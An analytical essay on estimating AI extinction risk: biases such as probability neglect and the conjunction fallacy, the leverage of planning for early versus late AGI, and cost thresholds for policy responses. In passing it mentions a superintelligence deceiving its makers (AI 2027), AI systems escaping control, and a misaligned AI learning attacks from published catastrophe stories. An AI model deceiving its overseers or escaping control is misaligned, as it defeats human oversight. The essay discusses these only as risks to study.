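The corrections for flawed arguments and for the optimizer's curse apply even to people who have no feelings about AI. The overconfidence objection also has a psychological premise, that high stakes distort people's judgement. Psychologists have found many such distortions, but they can make people too calm as well as too frightened. A distortion supports the objection only if it makes AI seem more dangerous than it is.

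### Probability neglect

In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked some people to imagine an experiment in which they might lose $20, and others one in which they might get a short, painful but harmless electric shock. Each person was given one probability of the bad outcome and said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The median person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the amounts were $7 and $10. If $10 is the right price for avoiding an almost certain shock, avoiding a 1% chance is worth about 10 cents, so the median offer of $7 was about 70 times too high.

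In a similar experiment, 83 law students at the University of Chicago said how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read only that the risk was of cancer, and others read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. The table gives medians for the first experiment and means for this one.

| Bad outcome | Payment at the lower probability | Payment at the higher probability | Ratio of probabilities | Ratio of payments |
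|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 (1%) | $18 (99%) | 99 | 18 |
| Electric shock | $7 (1%) | $10 (99%) | 99 | 1.4 |
| Cancer, plain description | $71 (1 in a million) | $194 (1 in 100,000) | 10 | 2.7 |
| Cancer, gruesome description | $133 (1 in a million) | $241 (1 in 100,000) | 10 | 1.8 |

The difference between responses to the two cancer descriptions was not statistically significant. But even the students who read the plain description would pay less than three times as much to avoid a risk ten times as large.

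Zeckhauser and Sunstein call this insensitivity to probability "probability neglect". They argue that when a risk is fearsome, people often exaggerate the benefits of measures against it. For AI, that would lead people to overestimate the chance that a measure makes a difference, and the estimate of that chance already has less evidence behind it than the other probabilities.

It is less clear that emotion is the cause. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, point out that people can multiply $20 by 1% but have no easy way to multiply a shock by anything. If that is the reason, people would be less sensitive to probability with even a dull household object than with cash. Makani and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment by Pachur and colleagues in which Swiss students said what they would pay to avoid side effects of a medicine, such as memory loss. The researchers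 used those sums to build matching choices about money. People tend to choose worse when the outcomes are emotional ones like these than in the matching choices about money, so the difference isn't due to how much they dislike each outcome. But a side effect is still not a number, so McGraw and colleagues' explanation could also be right.

The original work also failed to replicate in the one attempt listed in FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. In that attempt, Klein and colleagues (2018) tested whether emotionally attractive prizes appeal more when uncertain than when definite, and found a tiny effect in the opposite direction. They did not repeat the question about shocks. The original shock result may well be right, but relying on the factor of 70 would be unwise.

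Extinction by AI is both frightening and hard to put a price on, so people probably neglect its probability, whichever of these causes the neglect. That makes them overreact to a small risk, as the objection says, but it also makes them slow to react when a risk grows. Someone whose probability of early AGI rises from 5% to 50% should value a precaution against it about ten times as highly, but the experiments suggest a much smaller change. Probability neglect therefore supports the objection mainly for people who still think the probability is low.

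People sometimes ignore small risks. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, that adds up to a 1% chance of death.

### Detailed stories

Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman (1983, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*) ran on 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though every case in which both events happen is also a case in which relations are suspended. The conjunction fallacy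 is the mistake of thinking that two things are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all.

One defence of these analysts is that the mention of Poland gave them a reason for a break in relations that the others may not have thought of, so the others' estimates may have been too low. This defence doesn't work for another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, in which people could win $25 if the sequence they chose came up in a series of die rolls. Many chose a longer sequence over a shorter one it contained, even though the shorter one was more likely to come up. Still, a detailed story can alert people to a possibility they had overlooked, even if it can also lead them into errors of logic.

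The detail in *AI 2027* makes it easy to overestimate how likely its story is. It describes, almost month by month, an arms race with China, the theft of an AI model and a superintelligence that deceives its makers. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky imagines interrupting a futurist's story about an arms race to ask how anyone knows it will be China. A story with 20 steps, each 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has only a 12% chance of coming true.

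AI 2027 does not present its scenario as a certainty. The introduction describes it as close to what the team considered the most likely course of events, and says that their median dates for AGI were somewhat later. It compares the exercise to American war games about Taiwan, and argues that writing out the whole sequence helps people notice questions they would otherwise miss, and that specific predictions let others check later who was right. The scenario also has two endings, one in which AI wipes out humanity and one in which people keep control of it. These are sensible choices, but a reader may still remember the extinction and forget the caveats, especially since the title gives a date.

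Sceptics can misuse the same arithmetic. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, argues in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017) that every AI apocalypse requires a long series of ifs. He quotes the engineer Alan Winfield, who lists five: people build AI equal to a human, it comes to fully understand how it works, it makes itself superintelligent, it starts to consume resources, and people fail to switch it off. Winfield concludes that the risk is improbable. But if each step has a 50% chance given the ones before, the chain has a 3% chance, the same as the AI experts' median estimate of extinction in the 2022 tournament. At 80% per step, the chance rises to 33%.

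Multiplying the probabilities along a chain of steps also gives the risk of only one route to disaster, so it underestimates the total risk if there are others. An AI system that never understood its own workings might still help someone make a biological weapon. If ten independent routes each had a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%.

### Who makes the estimates

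Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who believe in AI's power are more likely to study it. A similar selection affects which arguments people work on. A small community has spent more than two decades developing the case that AI could kill everyone. Someone who hears that case and puts the risk at one in a million is unlikely to spend years on a rebuttal. Newcomers will then find that the worried side has an answer to every objection, whether or not its case is sound.

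This imbalance makes winning most of the arguments weaker evidence than it feels like, but it doesn't mean that the worried side is wrong. Biologists have an answer to every creationist objection too, and the biologists are right. The imbalance also matters less as a debate gets older, because the hundredth argument is less likely than the tenth to change anyone's mind.

Social pressure can have the same effect. Some people report that friends who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety researchers live, come to think the risk is higher. They may have heard better arguments there, or they may want to fit in. If ten of them adopt the estimate of one person they respect, their estimates look independent but together provide no more evidence than that person's alone.

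People may also state high estimates for effect. A cautious outsider might hear that an expert puts the risk at 80%, allow for the expert's enthusiasm, and settle on 5%. An expert who expects this has a reason to exaggerate, though there is no good evidence that experts do so, and some people who know them doubt it. The outsider's 5% is also suspect. It is a popular figure, perhaps because it is a polite way to say that one can't rule something out, but one can't rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000 either.

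Money gives people reasons both to overstate the danger of AI and to understate it. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, observes that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field's early days, and attributes this to vague theories, the researchers' worldviews and the temptation to profit from the excitement. A company that warns that its product could end civilisation is also telling investors that the product is powerful. But companies that fear regulation, and employees who own their shares, gain if the public thinks the danger is remote. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction and went on building AI, which could reflect sincere worry in the middle of a race or could be advertising.

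*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) compares doubts about AI risk to other kinds of scientific scepticism and suggests ways to reduce them, at least among AI researchers. This assumes that the sceptics are wrong. People who deny climate change reject a huge body of measurements, but no comparable body of measurements exists for extinction by AI. Critics should show that a belief is mistaken before asking what psychological flaw produced it, and that applies equally to sceptics who call people worried about AI a doomsday cult.

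### Failed predictions of doomsday

Shermer also argues from history, citing "the zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". The number is hard to dispute, since no apocalypse has happened, but it's unclear how relevant it is to AI.

Like the Earth's survival in the debate about colliders, this record is weak evidence, because survivors will always find that no prediction of extinction has come true. Ćirković and colleagues (2010) call this blind spot an "anthropic shadow". But many failed prophets predicted floods, fires or wars that would have left survivors, and these failures show that calculating the date of the end from scripture doesn't work. They are much weaker evidence against a forecaster who gives extinction a 10% chance, and who therefore expects it not to happen.

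Suppose we ignore this problem and treat all such predictions alike. According to a simple rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, after n failures in a row the probability of success next time is

1/(n + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession gives the next prophecy about a 1% chance of coming true after 100 have failed. It would take about 260 failures to bring that down to 0.38%, the median superforecaster's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction before 2100. The rule's estimates are generous, because it starts by assuming that every success rate is equally likely. But the chance is still not zero, even if no prophecy has ever come true.

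Shermer has also chosen a reference class that suits his argument. Experts' warnings about disasters that leave survivors have a much better record. Epidemiologists warned for years about a pandemic like the one that began in 2019. In July 2004, American officials rehearsed their response to a hurricane that flooded New Orleans, and Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. The planners had expected more than 60,000 deaths, though, which was about 30 times too high, as Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people.

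This class is biased too, since people remember the warnings that came true. Some warnings also lead people to prevent the disaster described. Programmers spent years repairing old software before January 2000, little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the danger was serious. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to reference classes applies equally to Shermer's argument that extinction by AI is unlikely.

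Critics also accuse believers of never learning from failed predictions. The usual evidence is *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologist Leon Festinger and colleagues about a small group that expected a great flood in December 1954. According to the book, members tried harder to win converts after the flood failed to arrive. In 2025, Thomas Kelly used newly unsealed archives to argue that the members had been seeking converts well before the date and soon gave up their beliefs after it, and that the researchers had manipulated them. So the book is a poor guide to how AI forecasters will react if AGI is late. The AI Futures Project has at least moved its forecast dates both earlier and later.

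Shermer's last point is that AI develops slowly enough to leave plenty of time for safety measures. That was a reasonable view in 2017, but most forecasters have since underestimated the pace of progress.

### Which way the errors push

Some of the best-documented errors make people too calm. *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) reports 11 experiments on why people hardly pay more for a larger quantity of a public good, or pay less for two goods together than the separate prices imply. *Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) distinguishes valuing things by calculation, where quantity matters throughout the range, from valuing them by feeling, where it matters much less. Sadness doesn't grow in proportion to the number of deaths, so people who judge by feeling can underestimate how much worse 8 billion deaths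 would be than a million.

Insensitivity to the number of deaths could easily outweigh probability neglect. Suppose someone feels that 8 billion deaths are 100 times as bad as 1,000 deaths, although the number of deaths is 8 million times as large. That person undervalues preventing extinction by a factor of 80,000 relative to preventing the smaller disaster, far more than the factor of 70 for the electric shock. The 100 is invented, so the comparison shows only that the errors that make people worry too little can be very large.

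The prospect of utopia can also make AI seem safer. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (Efendić et al., 2021) repeated an earlier experiment and found the same pattern across three technologies. People who learned that a technology had greater benefits judged its risks to be lower, and people who learned that it had greater risks judged its benefits to be lower. They were probably basing both judgements on a general feeling about the technology. But the argument from stakes requires us to believe that AGI could bring both enormous benefits and enormous harm. Enthusiasts will tend to underestimate the danger, and people who dread AGI will tend to underestimate the benefits lost by delaying it.

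Other effects increase alarm. The economist Kip Viscusi gave people conflicting reports about a risk, one from government and one from industry, and they trusted the more frightening report whichever source it came from. People also become more worried about an unlikely danger when they discuss it, even if they mostly hear trustworthy reassurance. More public debate about AI might therefore increase fear even if the sceptics win it.

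No experiment has measured all these effects together for AI, so their net effect is unknown. Its direction probably depends on how people reach their judgements. People who go by feeling could take the risk too seriously or not seriously enough. They may never picture extinction by AI, because it sounds like science fiction, or they may picture it and be very frightened but still fail to grasp its scale.

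People who calculate the expected loss, by contrast, give 8 billion lives their full weight, so insensitivity to scale no longer offsets an exaggerated probability. Many of them also chose the subject because it worried them, and they spend their time with others who did the same. The overconfidence objection therefore applies more plausibly to the people who make the argument from stakes than to the public they want to persuade. It gives them a reason to lower their probability estimates somewhat, though no experiment shows by how much.

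### Separating stories from prices

Explaining probabilities better helps a little. In experiments that compared nuclear waste with radon, a natural radioactive gas, people's outrage about the waste affected their sense of danger about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. When researchers added comparisons with everyday risks, outrage still had the effect of a 2,000-fold difference. Opponents can also temporarily argue each other's case, and funders could pay able sceptics to spend years working on the sceptical case.

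*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a more ambitious remedy. One team would write detailed stories of AI catastrophes. A separate group with insurance experience would estimate how often each catastrophe would happen and how much damage it would do. The organisers would publish the story and the combined estimates, then start again with a new story.

The American government already does part of this for terrorism. It sent insurers a scenario in which a car bomb with 100 pounds of explosive and a load of radioactive caesium goes off at a named street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specifies the time of day and the wind direction. The government asked the insurers what they would lose, but not how likely the attack is, which is the harder question for AI.

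Carpenter and colleagues use a model to show why the stories are useful. An analyst who never speculates will notice only a fraction π of the catastrophes that a team of writers could imagine, and so will underestimate their total expected loss by a fraction 1 − π. Suppose these catastrophes together happen once every 1,000 years on average and cost $1 trillion each. The expected loss is then $1 billion a year, and an analyst who notices a fifth of them will leave out $800 million of it.

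Separate pricing is meant to correct for writers overestimating the probability of their own stories. A writer who has spent months on a story may find it hard to call it improbable, but an underwriter has no such attachment and can give it a frequency close to zero. But if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, separate pricing can make the overestimate worse. One inflated estimate could push the total past the point at which a regulator would ban or delay AI, especially in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute it.

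Calm underwriters improve the estimate only if their errors get smaller as the catastrophe gets larger, which is questionable. According to the overconfidence objection, their errors get larger. *Dark Speculation* presents a formal model rather than a trial, so it has no evidence on this point. Insurers know a lot about bombs and buildings, but they have no records of AI systems escaping control. They also have little reason to price extinction carefully, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

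Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other problems. Writers may prefer dramatic stories, or ones that resemble what they have already read. Criminals or a misaligned AI system could learn from the published stories, and the AI might then choose an attack that nobody had described. Keeping some stories secret would reduce that danger but make it harder for outsiders to check the work.

The procedure could also guard against the conjunction fallacy. Any story as detailed as *AI 2027* is improbable, so the total risk could be high even if each story is given a low price. Before reading any of the stories, the underwriters could estimate the probability that AI kills at least a billion people by any route, then estimate it again afterwards. If the second estimate were much higher, they would have to name the routes they had overlooked. An underwriter who could not name any would have good reason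 to return to the first estimate.

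## When an early-AGI scenario deserves more weight than its probability

Suppose someone has corrected for bias and flawed arguments as well as they can, and still gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. It doesn't follow that they should devote 20% of their effort to that possibility, because their work might do more good if AGI comes early than if it comes late, or less. The leverage of an action is its expected effect given that a particular timeline is the true one. The most practical form of the argument from stakes gives each timeline a weight:

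weight = probability × leverage.

This form of the argument doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or astronomical numbers of future people. It compares ways of working on AI, so someone who has already decided to do such work can use it without settling how bad extinction would be. Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on* that people have paid far more attention to the probabilities than to the leverage.

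### Why early scenarios may offer more leverage

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) made an early version of the argument, when almost everyone thought AGI was much more likely to come late than soon. It compared safety work that assumes human-level AI within 20 years with work that assumes it is 20 to 70 years away. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it grows roughly with the logarithm of the work done. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so each extra researcher-year helps about ten times as much in the smaller field. If AGI comes early, fewer people will have had time to work on safety, so each person's work will make more difference.

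The value of an hour spent on early AGI, divided by the value of an hour spent on later AGI, is then

The weight an early-AGI scenario deserves relative to a later one is the product of three ratios: the probability of the early scenario divided by that of the later one, the relevance of today's work to the early scenario divided by its relevance to the later one, and the total work done if AGI comes later divided by the total done if it comes early. The early scenario deserves more weight than its probability alone would give it when the product of the last two ratios is greater than one.

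Cotton-Barratt collected guesses for each ratio from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these medians, work on early AGI is about three times as valuable as work on later AGI, even though early AGI is less than a quarter as likely. But combining the lowest guesses makes early work worth about an eighth as much as later work, and combining the highest makes it worth 150 times as much.

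A second model reverses the result. It assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1% boost to a field today is still a 1% boost decades later. With logarithmic returns, that boost is worth the same whenever AGI arrives, so the only advantage of work on early AGI is that people have done less of it so far (a third as much, by the median guess). Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on later AGI about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expects the truth to lie between them.

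*Timelines to what?*, Trevor Levin's essay in Multiplier, summarizes more recent arguments by Ryan Greenblatt. If AGI comes late, world leaders will probably have started working on the problem, and current projects will have had time to succeed. If it comes soon, we probably know which companies will build it, which techniques they will use and which politicians will be in charge, so we can target our efforts better.

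People often add that early AGI is more dangerous, which leaves more risk to remove. That is true only up to a point. In a common S-shaped model of success, the effect of a small extra effort is proportional to

risk × (1 − risk).

The risk multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.09 when the risk is 10%, 0.25 when it is 50%, and only about 0.01 when it is 99%. Someone who thinks early AGI would almost certainly kill everyone should therefore give more weight to later scenarios, where effort is more likely to change the result.

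The evidence that raised the probability of early AGI in November 2026 may also suggest that early AGI would be more dangerous. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence for shorter timelines and moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating after AI research is fully automated, until AI reaches superintelligence. The extra danger could raise or lower leverage, depending on how likely catastrophe already was.

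### Planning for the 10% date

A simpler proposal is to prepare for the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, instead of the date by which it has a 50% chance. Its supporters argue that planning for the median date risks everyone's lives because there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives sooner. They add that if astronomers gave aliens a 10% chance of landing within 10 to 15 years, nobody would plan for the median arrival date.

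The rule makes more difference when a forecaster's probabilities are more widely spread. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026, Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI. He defines this as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, which puts his 10% date at about 2029, nine years before the median. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast at that time, for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, had a 10% date of 2027 and a median of 2030. Anyone who now gives such AI at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028 has hardly any time to prepare before their 10% date.

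The choice of 10% is also less principled than it looks. Suppose each year of being ready too early costs E, and each year of being ready too late costs L. The best date to aim for is the one by which the probability of AGI reaches

E/(E + L).

If being ready a year late is as bad as being ready a year early, the right date to prepare for is the median, by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived. If being late is nine times as bad, it is the 10% date. If being late means extinction, the ratio could be far higher than nine, and this rule might give the 1% date, which may already have passed. In practice, the limit is how fast people can prepare without doing it badly. The 10% date is a reasonable reminder that the median is too late for some precautions, but the same date can't be right for both an emergency plan that takes a month and a treaty that takes a decade.

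### What the future is worth in 2027, 2035 and 2045

Preventing a catastrophe is worth more if the future that follows is better, and how good that future is may depend on when AGI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, examines this neglected part of leverage. They date their scenarios by when AI research is fully automated, which could happen before AGI.

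In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies builds AGI first. AI then improves very fast, mostly through better software, in a world with no binding international agreements and little government spending on safety. The people who worry about AI are rich because many own shares in AI companies, but they don't have time to spend most of the money. In the 2035 scenario, the United States probably still leads, though China might. Society has had a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as today's, and progress after automation is slower. By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead, and people may have capable, controlled AI workers to help with the transition.

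MacAskill and Taylor then separate two ways of doing good:

takeover impact = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of the future if AI doesn't take over,

trajectory impact = increase in the value of that future × probability that AI doesn't take over.

*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* measures the value of a future on a scale from 0, for one after an AI takeover, to 1, for the best achievable. Suppose the probability of avoiding takeover is 80% and a future without takeover would be worth 0.25. Raising the probability to 82% adds 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005 to the expected value. Raising the value of a future without takeover to 0.26, perhaps by making coups harder, adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008.

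Each of them estimated the value of a future without takeover by guessing the chance of clearing each of four hurdles over roughly the next century and multiplying the results.

| Hurdle | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
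| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| People reflect well and strike good bargains | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Published value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's values are several times as high as MacAskill's, but only the ratios between dates affect which date to work on. From these ratios, Forethought concludes that the future is worth about 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and 55–90% more than if it comes in 2045. The second range should be roughly 60–75%, because Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, but the future is still worth the most if automation comes in 2035.

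The early scenario loses value mainly because a fast, surprising change makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Taylor puts the chance of such a coup at 22% if the United States gains a decisive advantage in 2027, and at 7% if it does so in 2045. In the late scenario, the main loss comes from the greater chance that authoritarian governments, especially China's, will control the future. Taylor gives Chinese dominance a 50% chance of leaving nearly all power with a handful of people. If that chance were no higher than under American dominance, Taylor's value for 2045 would rise from 0.16 to 0.20 and the value for 2035 from 0.27 to 0.31, so 2035 would still be ahead if nothing else in the table changed.

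MacAskill and Taylor call this a rough research note and several of the inputs "illegible guesses". They initially thought that later scenarios would have the best futures, and they admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. They agree about 2035, but not independently, since MacAskill credits Taylor with one of the arguments behind the estimates. They consider the concept more important than the figures, which seems right, because even a 50% difference in value is small compared with the disagreements over probability and over how much risk anyone can remove.

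### Different advice for researchers and funders

People who want to prevent an AI takeover can use the ratio as a test. If they could lower the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, they have more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could lower it there by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points.

MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start at once pass this test. Skilled people would be scarcer than money in 2027, because nobody can train thousands of researchers or set up large organisations in a few months. Funders probably fail the test for the same reason. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a hurry, and waiting might let funders pay for AI workers, which need no recruitment and can multiply as fast as the money allows.

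Money can also grow in the meantime. The effective altruism movement, which provides much of the field's funding, has grown by 10–25% a year, and at those rates its resources would be two to six times as large after eight years. But governments and other donors would also have had eight more years to act, so each dollar might achieve less. Cotton-Barratt's two models differ on the same question of whether early work multiplies itself or only adds to a total that others would have reached anyway.

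For work that improves the future in other ways, such as protecting democracy, Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on timelines of ten years or more. Such work helps only if humanity avoids a takeover, which MacAskill and Taylor think is more likely when people have had longer to prepare. They may be wrong, because today's AI systems learn from human writing, which may make them easier to align than whatever replaces them. Safety researchers also have friends and colleagues at the leading companies now, and would have much less influence over a government project in 2045, especially a Chinese one.

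### When the important decisions happen

All these scenarios treat the arrival of some kind of AI as the event that matters. Levin would rather forecast when people will make the decisions that most affect how AI turns out. People have probably made some of those decisions already, and they will make others after AGI, when they choose how to use it. Levin reports that Greenblatt endorsed a rough split of "decision importance" by period. The table shows this split and the shares Multiplier gets after weighting each period by a guess at leverage and rescaling the results to 100%.

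| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Levin applies this to someone considering a master's degree in public policy. The degree would take up 2027 and 2028 and make the person 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. With a single deadline at the end of 2033, the two options are equal, since seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effect. Using Greenblatt's shares, the student misses 15% of the important decisions and gains 40% of the next 45%, or 18%, so the degree is slightly better. With the adjusted shares, the student misses 44% and gains about 17%, so the degree is much worse.

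The degree stops being worthwhile once work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years. That is a small margin, and the multiplier of 3 is poorly supported. Levin took it from a 2024 internal survey about a slightly different question and says it may be totally wrong.

The calculation also exaggerates the case for hurrying. The arguments for high leverage concern worlds in which AGI comes soon, but some decisions made before 2029 will matter most in worlds where AGI comes in 2040. Greenblatt's 15% covers both, and the calculation triples all of it.

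### An example with three scenarios

The following example combines probability, achievable risk reduction and the value of the future. The probabilities and risk reductions are invented, while the relative values of the future lie about halfway between Taylor's and MacAskill's published estimates.

| Scenario | Probability | Achievable risk reduction | Relative value of the future | Product | Share of the total |
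|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 2 points | 1 | 0.40 | 35.6% |
| 2035 | 40% | 1 point | 1.4 | 0.56 | 49.8% |
| 2045 | 40% | 0.5 points | 0.82 | 0.164 | 14.6% |

The early scenario's share rises from 20% to about 36%. Correcting Taylor's figure for 2045 would lower that by less than half a point.

The 2 points already include the advantages of a neglected field and a higher risk, so multiplying the early scenario's weight again because few people work on it counts neglectedness twice.

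In this example, leverage multiplies the odds of the early scenario by 2.2, whatever its probability. A 1% chance gets a weight of about 2%, and a 5% chance gets about 10%. Extra leverage of this size can't make a very improbable scenario dominate. That would take leverage tens or hundreds of times higher, which an advocate would also have to defend.

The next table changes the inputs. When the early probability changes, the two later scenarios divide the rest equally.

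| Change | Early probability | Early share of the total | Scenario with the largest product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 36% | 2035 |
| Early risk reduction is 0.9 points | 20% | 20% | 2035 |
| Risk reduction is 1 point in every scenario | 20% | 18% | 2035 |
| Early risk reduction is 0.5 points | 20% | 12% | 2035 |
| A funder's reductions are 1, 1.5 and 1 points | 20% | 15% | 2035 |
| Early AGI is likelier | 50% | 69% | 2027 |
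| Early AGI is likelier, and reduction is 1 point in every scenario | 50% | 47% | 2027 |
| Early AGI is likelier, with the funder's reductions | 50% | 41% | 2035, narrowly |

The early reduction could easily fall to 0.9 points, and the extra weight would then disappear. For example, a project that needs five years to achieve anything cannot reduce the risk in 2027, however urgent the danger is.

A researcher shouldn't divide their time in proportion to these shares, either. If the reductions describe what one researcher could do with the coming year, that researcher should spend all of it on the scenario with the largest product of probability and reduction. On the original numbers, that is the 2035 scenario, even though the early scenario's share of the weight is nearly twice its probability. The early scenario overtakes it once its probability exceeds about 26%. For the funder, the threshold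 is about 51%. A whole community should spread its effort more widely, because the first hundred people to work on a scenario will take the best opportunities in it.

The dispute over probabilities therefore matters a good deal. Lifland and colleagues give AI that beats top experts a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, a range well above the researcher's threshold that includes the funder's. Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance within five years, below both thresholds. These forecasts are for different kinds of AI, and the thresholds come from invented numbers, but two people who accept the method could still choose opposite careers because they trust different forecasts.

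### Hedging and betting

Ord recommends hedging against early AGI by devoting somewhat more effort to it than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared if AGI came early. Betting on early AGI, by contrast, means acting as if it were certain. In *Broad Timelines*, he argues that governments hedge far too little, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have begun to bet on early AGI.

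Such a bet would mainly harm projects that take years to produce results, such as new fields of research, organisations and political careers. Ord almost didn't write *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close. Readers have since told him that it led them to work on these risks. He estimates that a new book would take about five years to have much effect. With a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book would keep 80% of its expected value.

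That figure allows for the book coming too late, but not for the extra leverage of the years it would miss. In the three-scenario example, a project that does nothing in the early scenario keeps 64% of the total weight. With early AGI at 50%, it keeps only 31%, and has to be more than three times as good in the later scenarios as a project that works equally well in all of them. Ord thinks some slow projects are better by much more than that. In an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he said that losing 20% or even 50% of a project's value matters little if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good. Few people can know in advance that their project would do that much good, but Ord's more modest guess, that the best option remains the best about half the time when it takes five to ten years, is easier to believe.

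Work done far in advance can also target the wrong risk. In an earlier essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord warned that someone could spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that the real danger was something else. He concluded that early effort should go mostly into choosing a direction and building the field, leaving more of the research on specific risks for later. This advice is hard to follow if AGI may arrive as soon as 2027. But work aimed at early AGI is not always wasted if AGI comes late, since the people who do it gain skills they can use on other problems. Switching from an urgent project to a slow one is usually easier than making up for a slow project that nobody started.

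Some people now recommend acting almost as if AGI will come early. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development. Jurkovic argues that most people in AI safety without technical skills should drop plans that won't produce results within 6 to 12 months, and instead press AI companies, California's government or, after a serious incident, the federal government for a pause or much slower development. Jurkovic would keep some technical researchers on alignment in case superintelligence comes soon anyway.

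For one person with the right contacts, this may well be the best choice. As advice to nearly everyone it is riskier, because even a median of early 2028 leaves half the probability after that date. A successful pause would also lengthen timelines, and nobody would have spent 2027 building the institutions and research that would then be valuable. Mowshowitz gives a better test for the whole set of plans. A plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

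No single project has to pass both halves of that test if different people specialise. Ord compares the situation to a town beside a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. Earthworks to divert the lava would take too long to help if the first group is right, so the town needs an evacuation plan now. But it should also start digging, because earthworks could save the town if the eruption is ten years away, whereas an evacuation would save only the people.

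## Which actions an uncertain forecast can justify

A town beside a volcano can write an evacuation plan in a few meetings, but if people left for good they would lose their homes. The same uncertain forecast can therefore justify the plan without justifying the move. Governments likewise need to weigh each possible response to AGI against its cost. They could require companies to report accidents, fund safety research, delay new models by a few months, or halt the most advanced work for decades. The halt might cost a million times as much as the accident reports.

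### A threshold for each action

If an action costs C and lowers the probability of a loss L from p to p − d, the expected loss falls from p × L to (p − d) × L, a saving of d × L. The action is worth taking when

d × L > C.

Here d is the chance of making a difference. It equals the risk of catastrophe multiplied by the share of that risk that the action removes, so the smallest risk that justifies an action is

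C ÷ (L × share removed).

L is the loss if all 8 billion people now alive die. At $1.25 million per life, L is $10 quadrillion. That value per life is well below the American figure because most people live in poorer countries. The costs and shares in the table are invented.

| Action | Cost | Smallest worthwhile d | Share of the risk removed | Smallest risk that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
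| Incident reporting | $100 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Safety research | $10 billion | 1 in a million | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Six-month delay | $1 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 1 in 500 |
| Twenty-year halt | $100 trillion | 1 in 100 | 50% | 1 in 50 |

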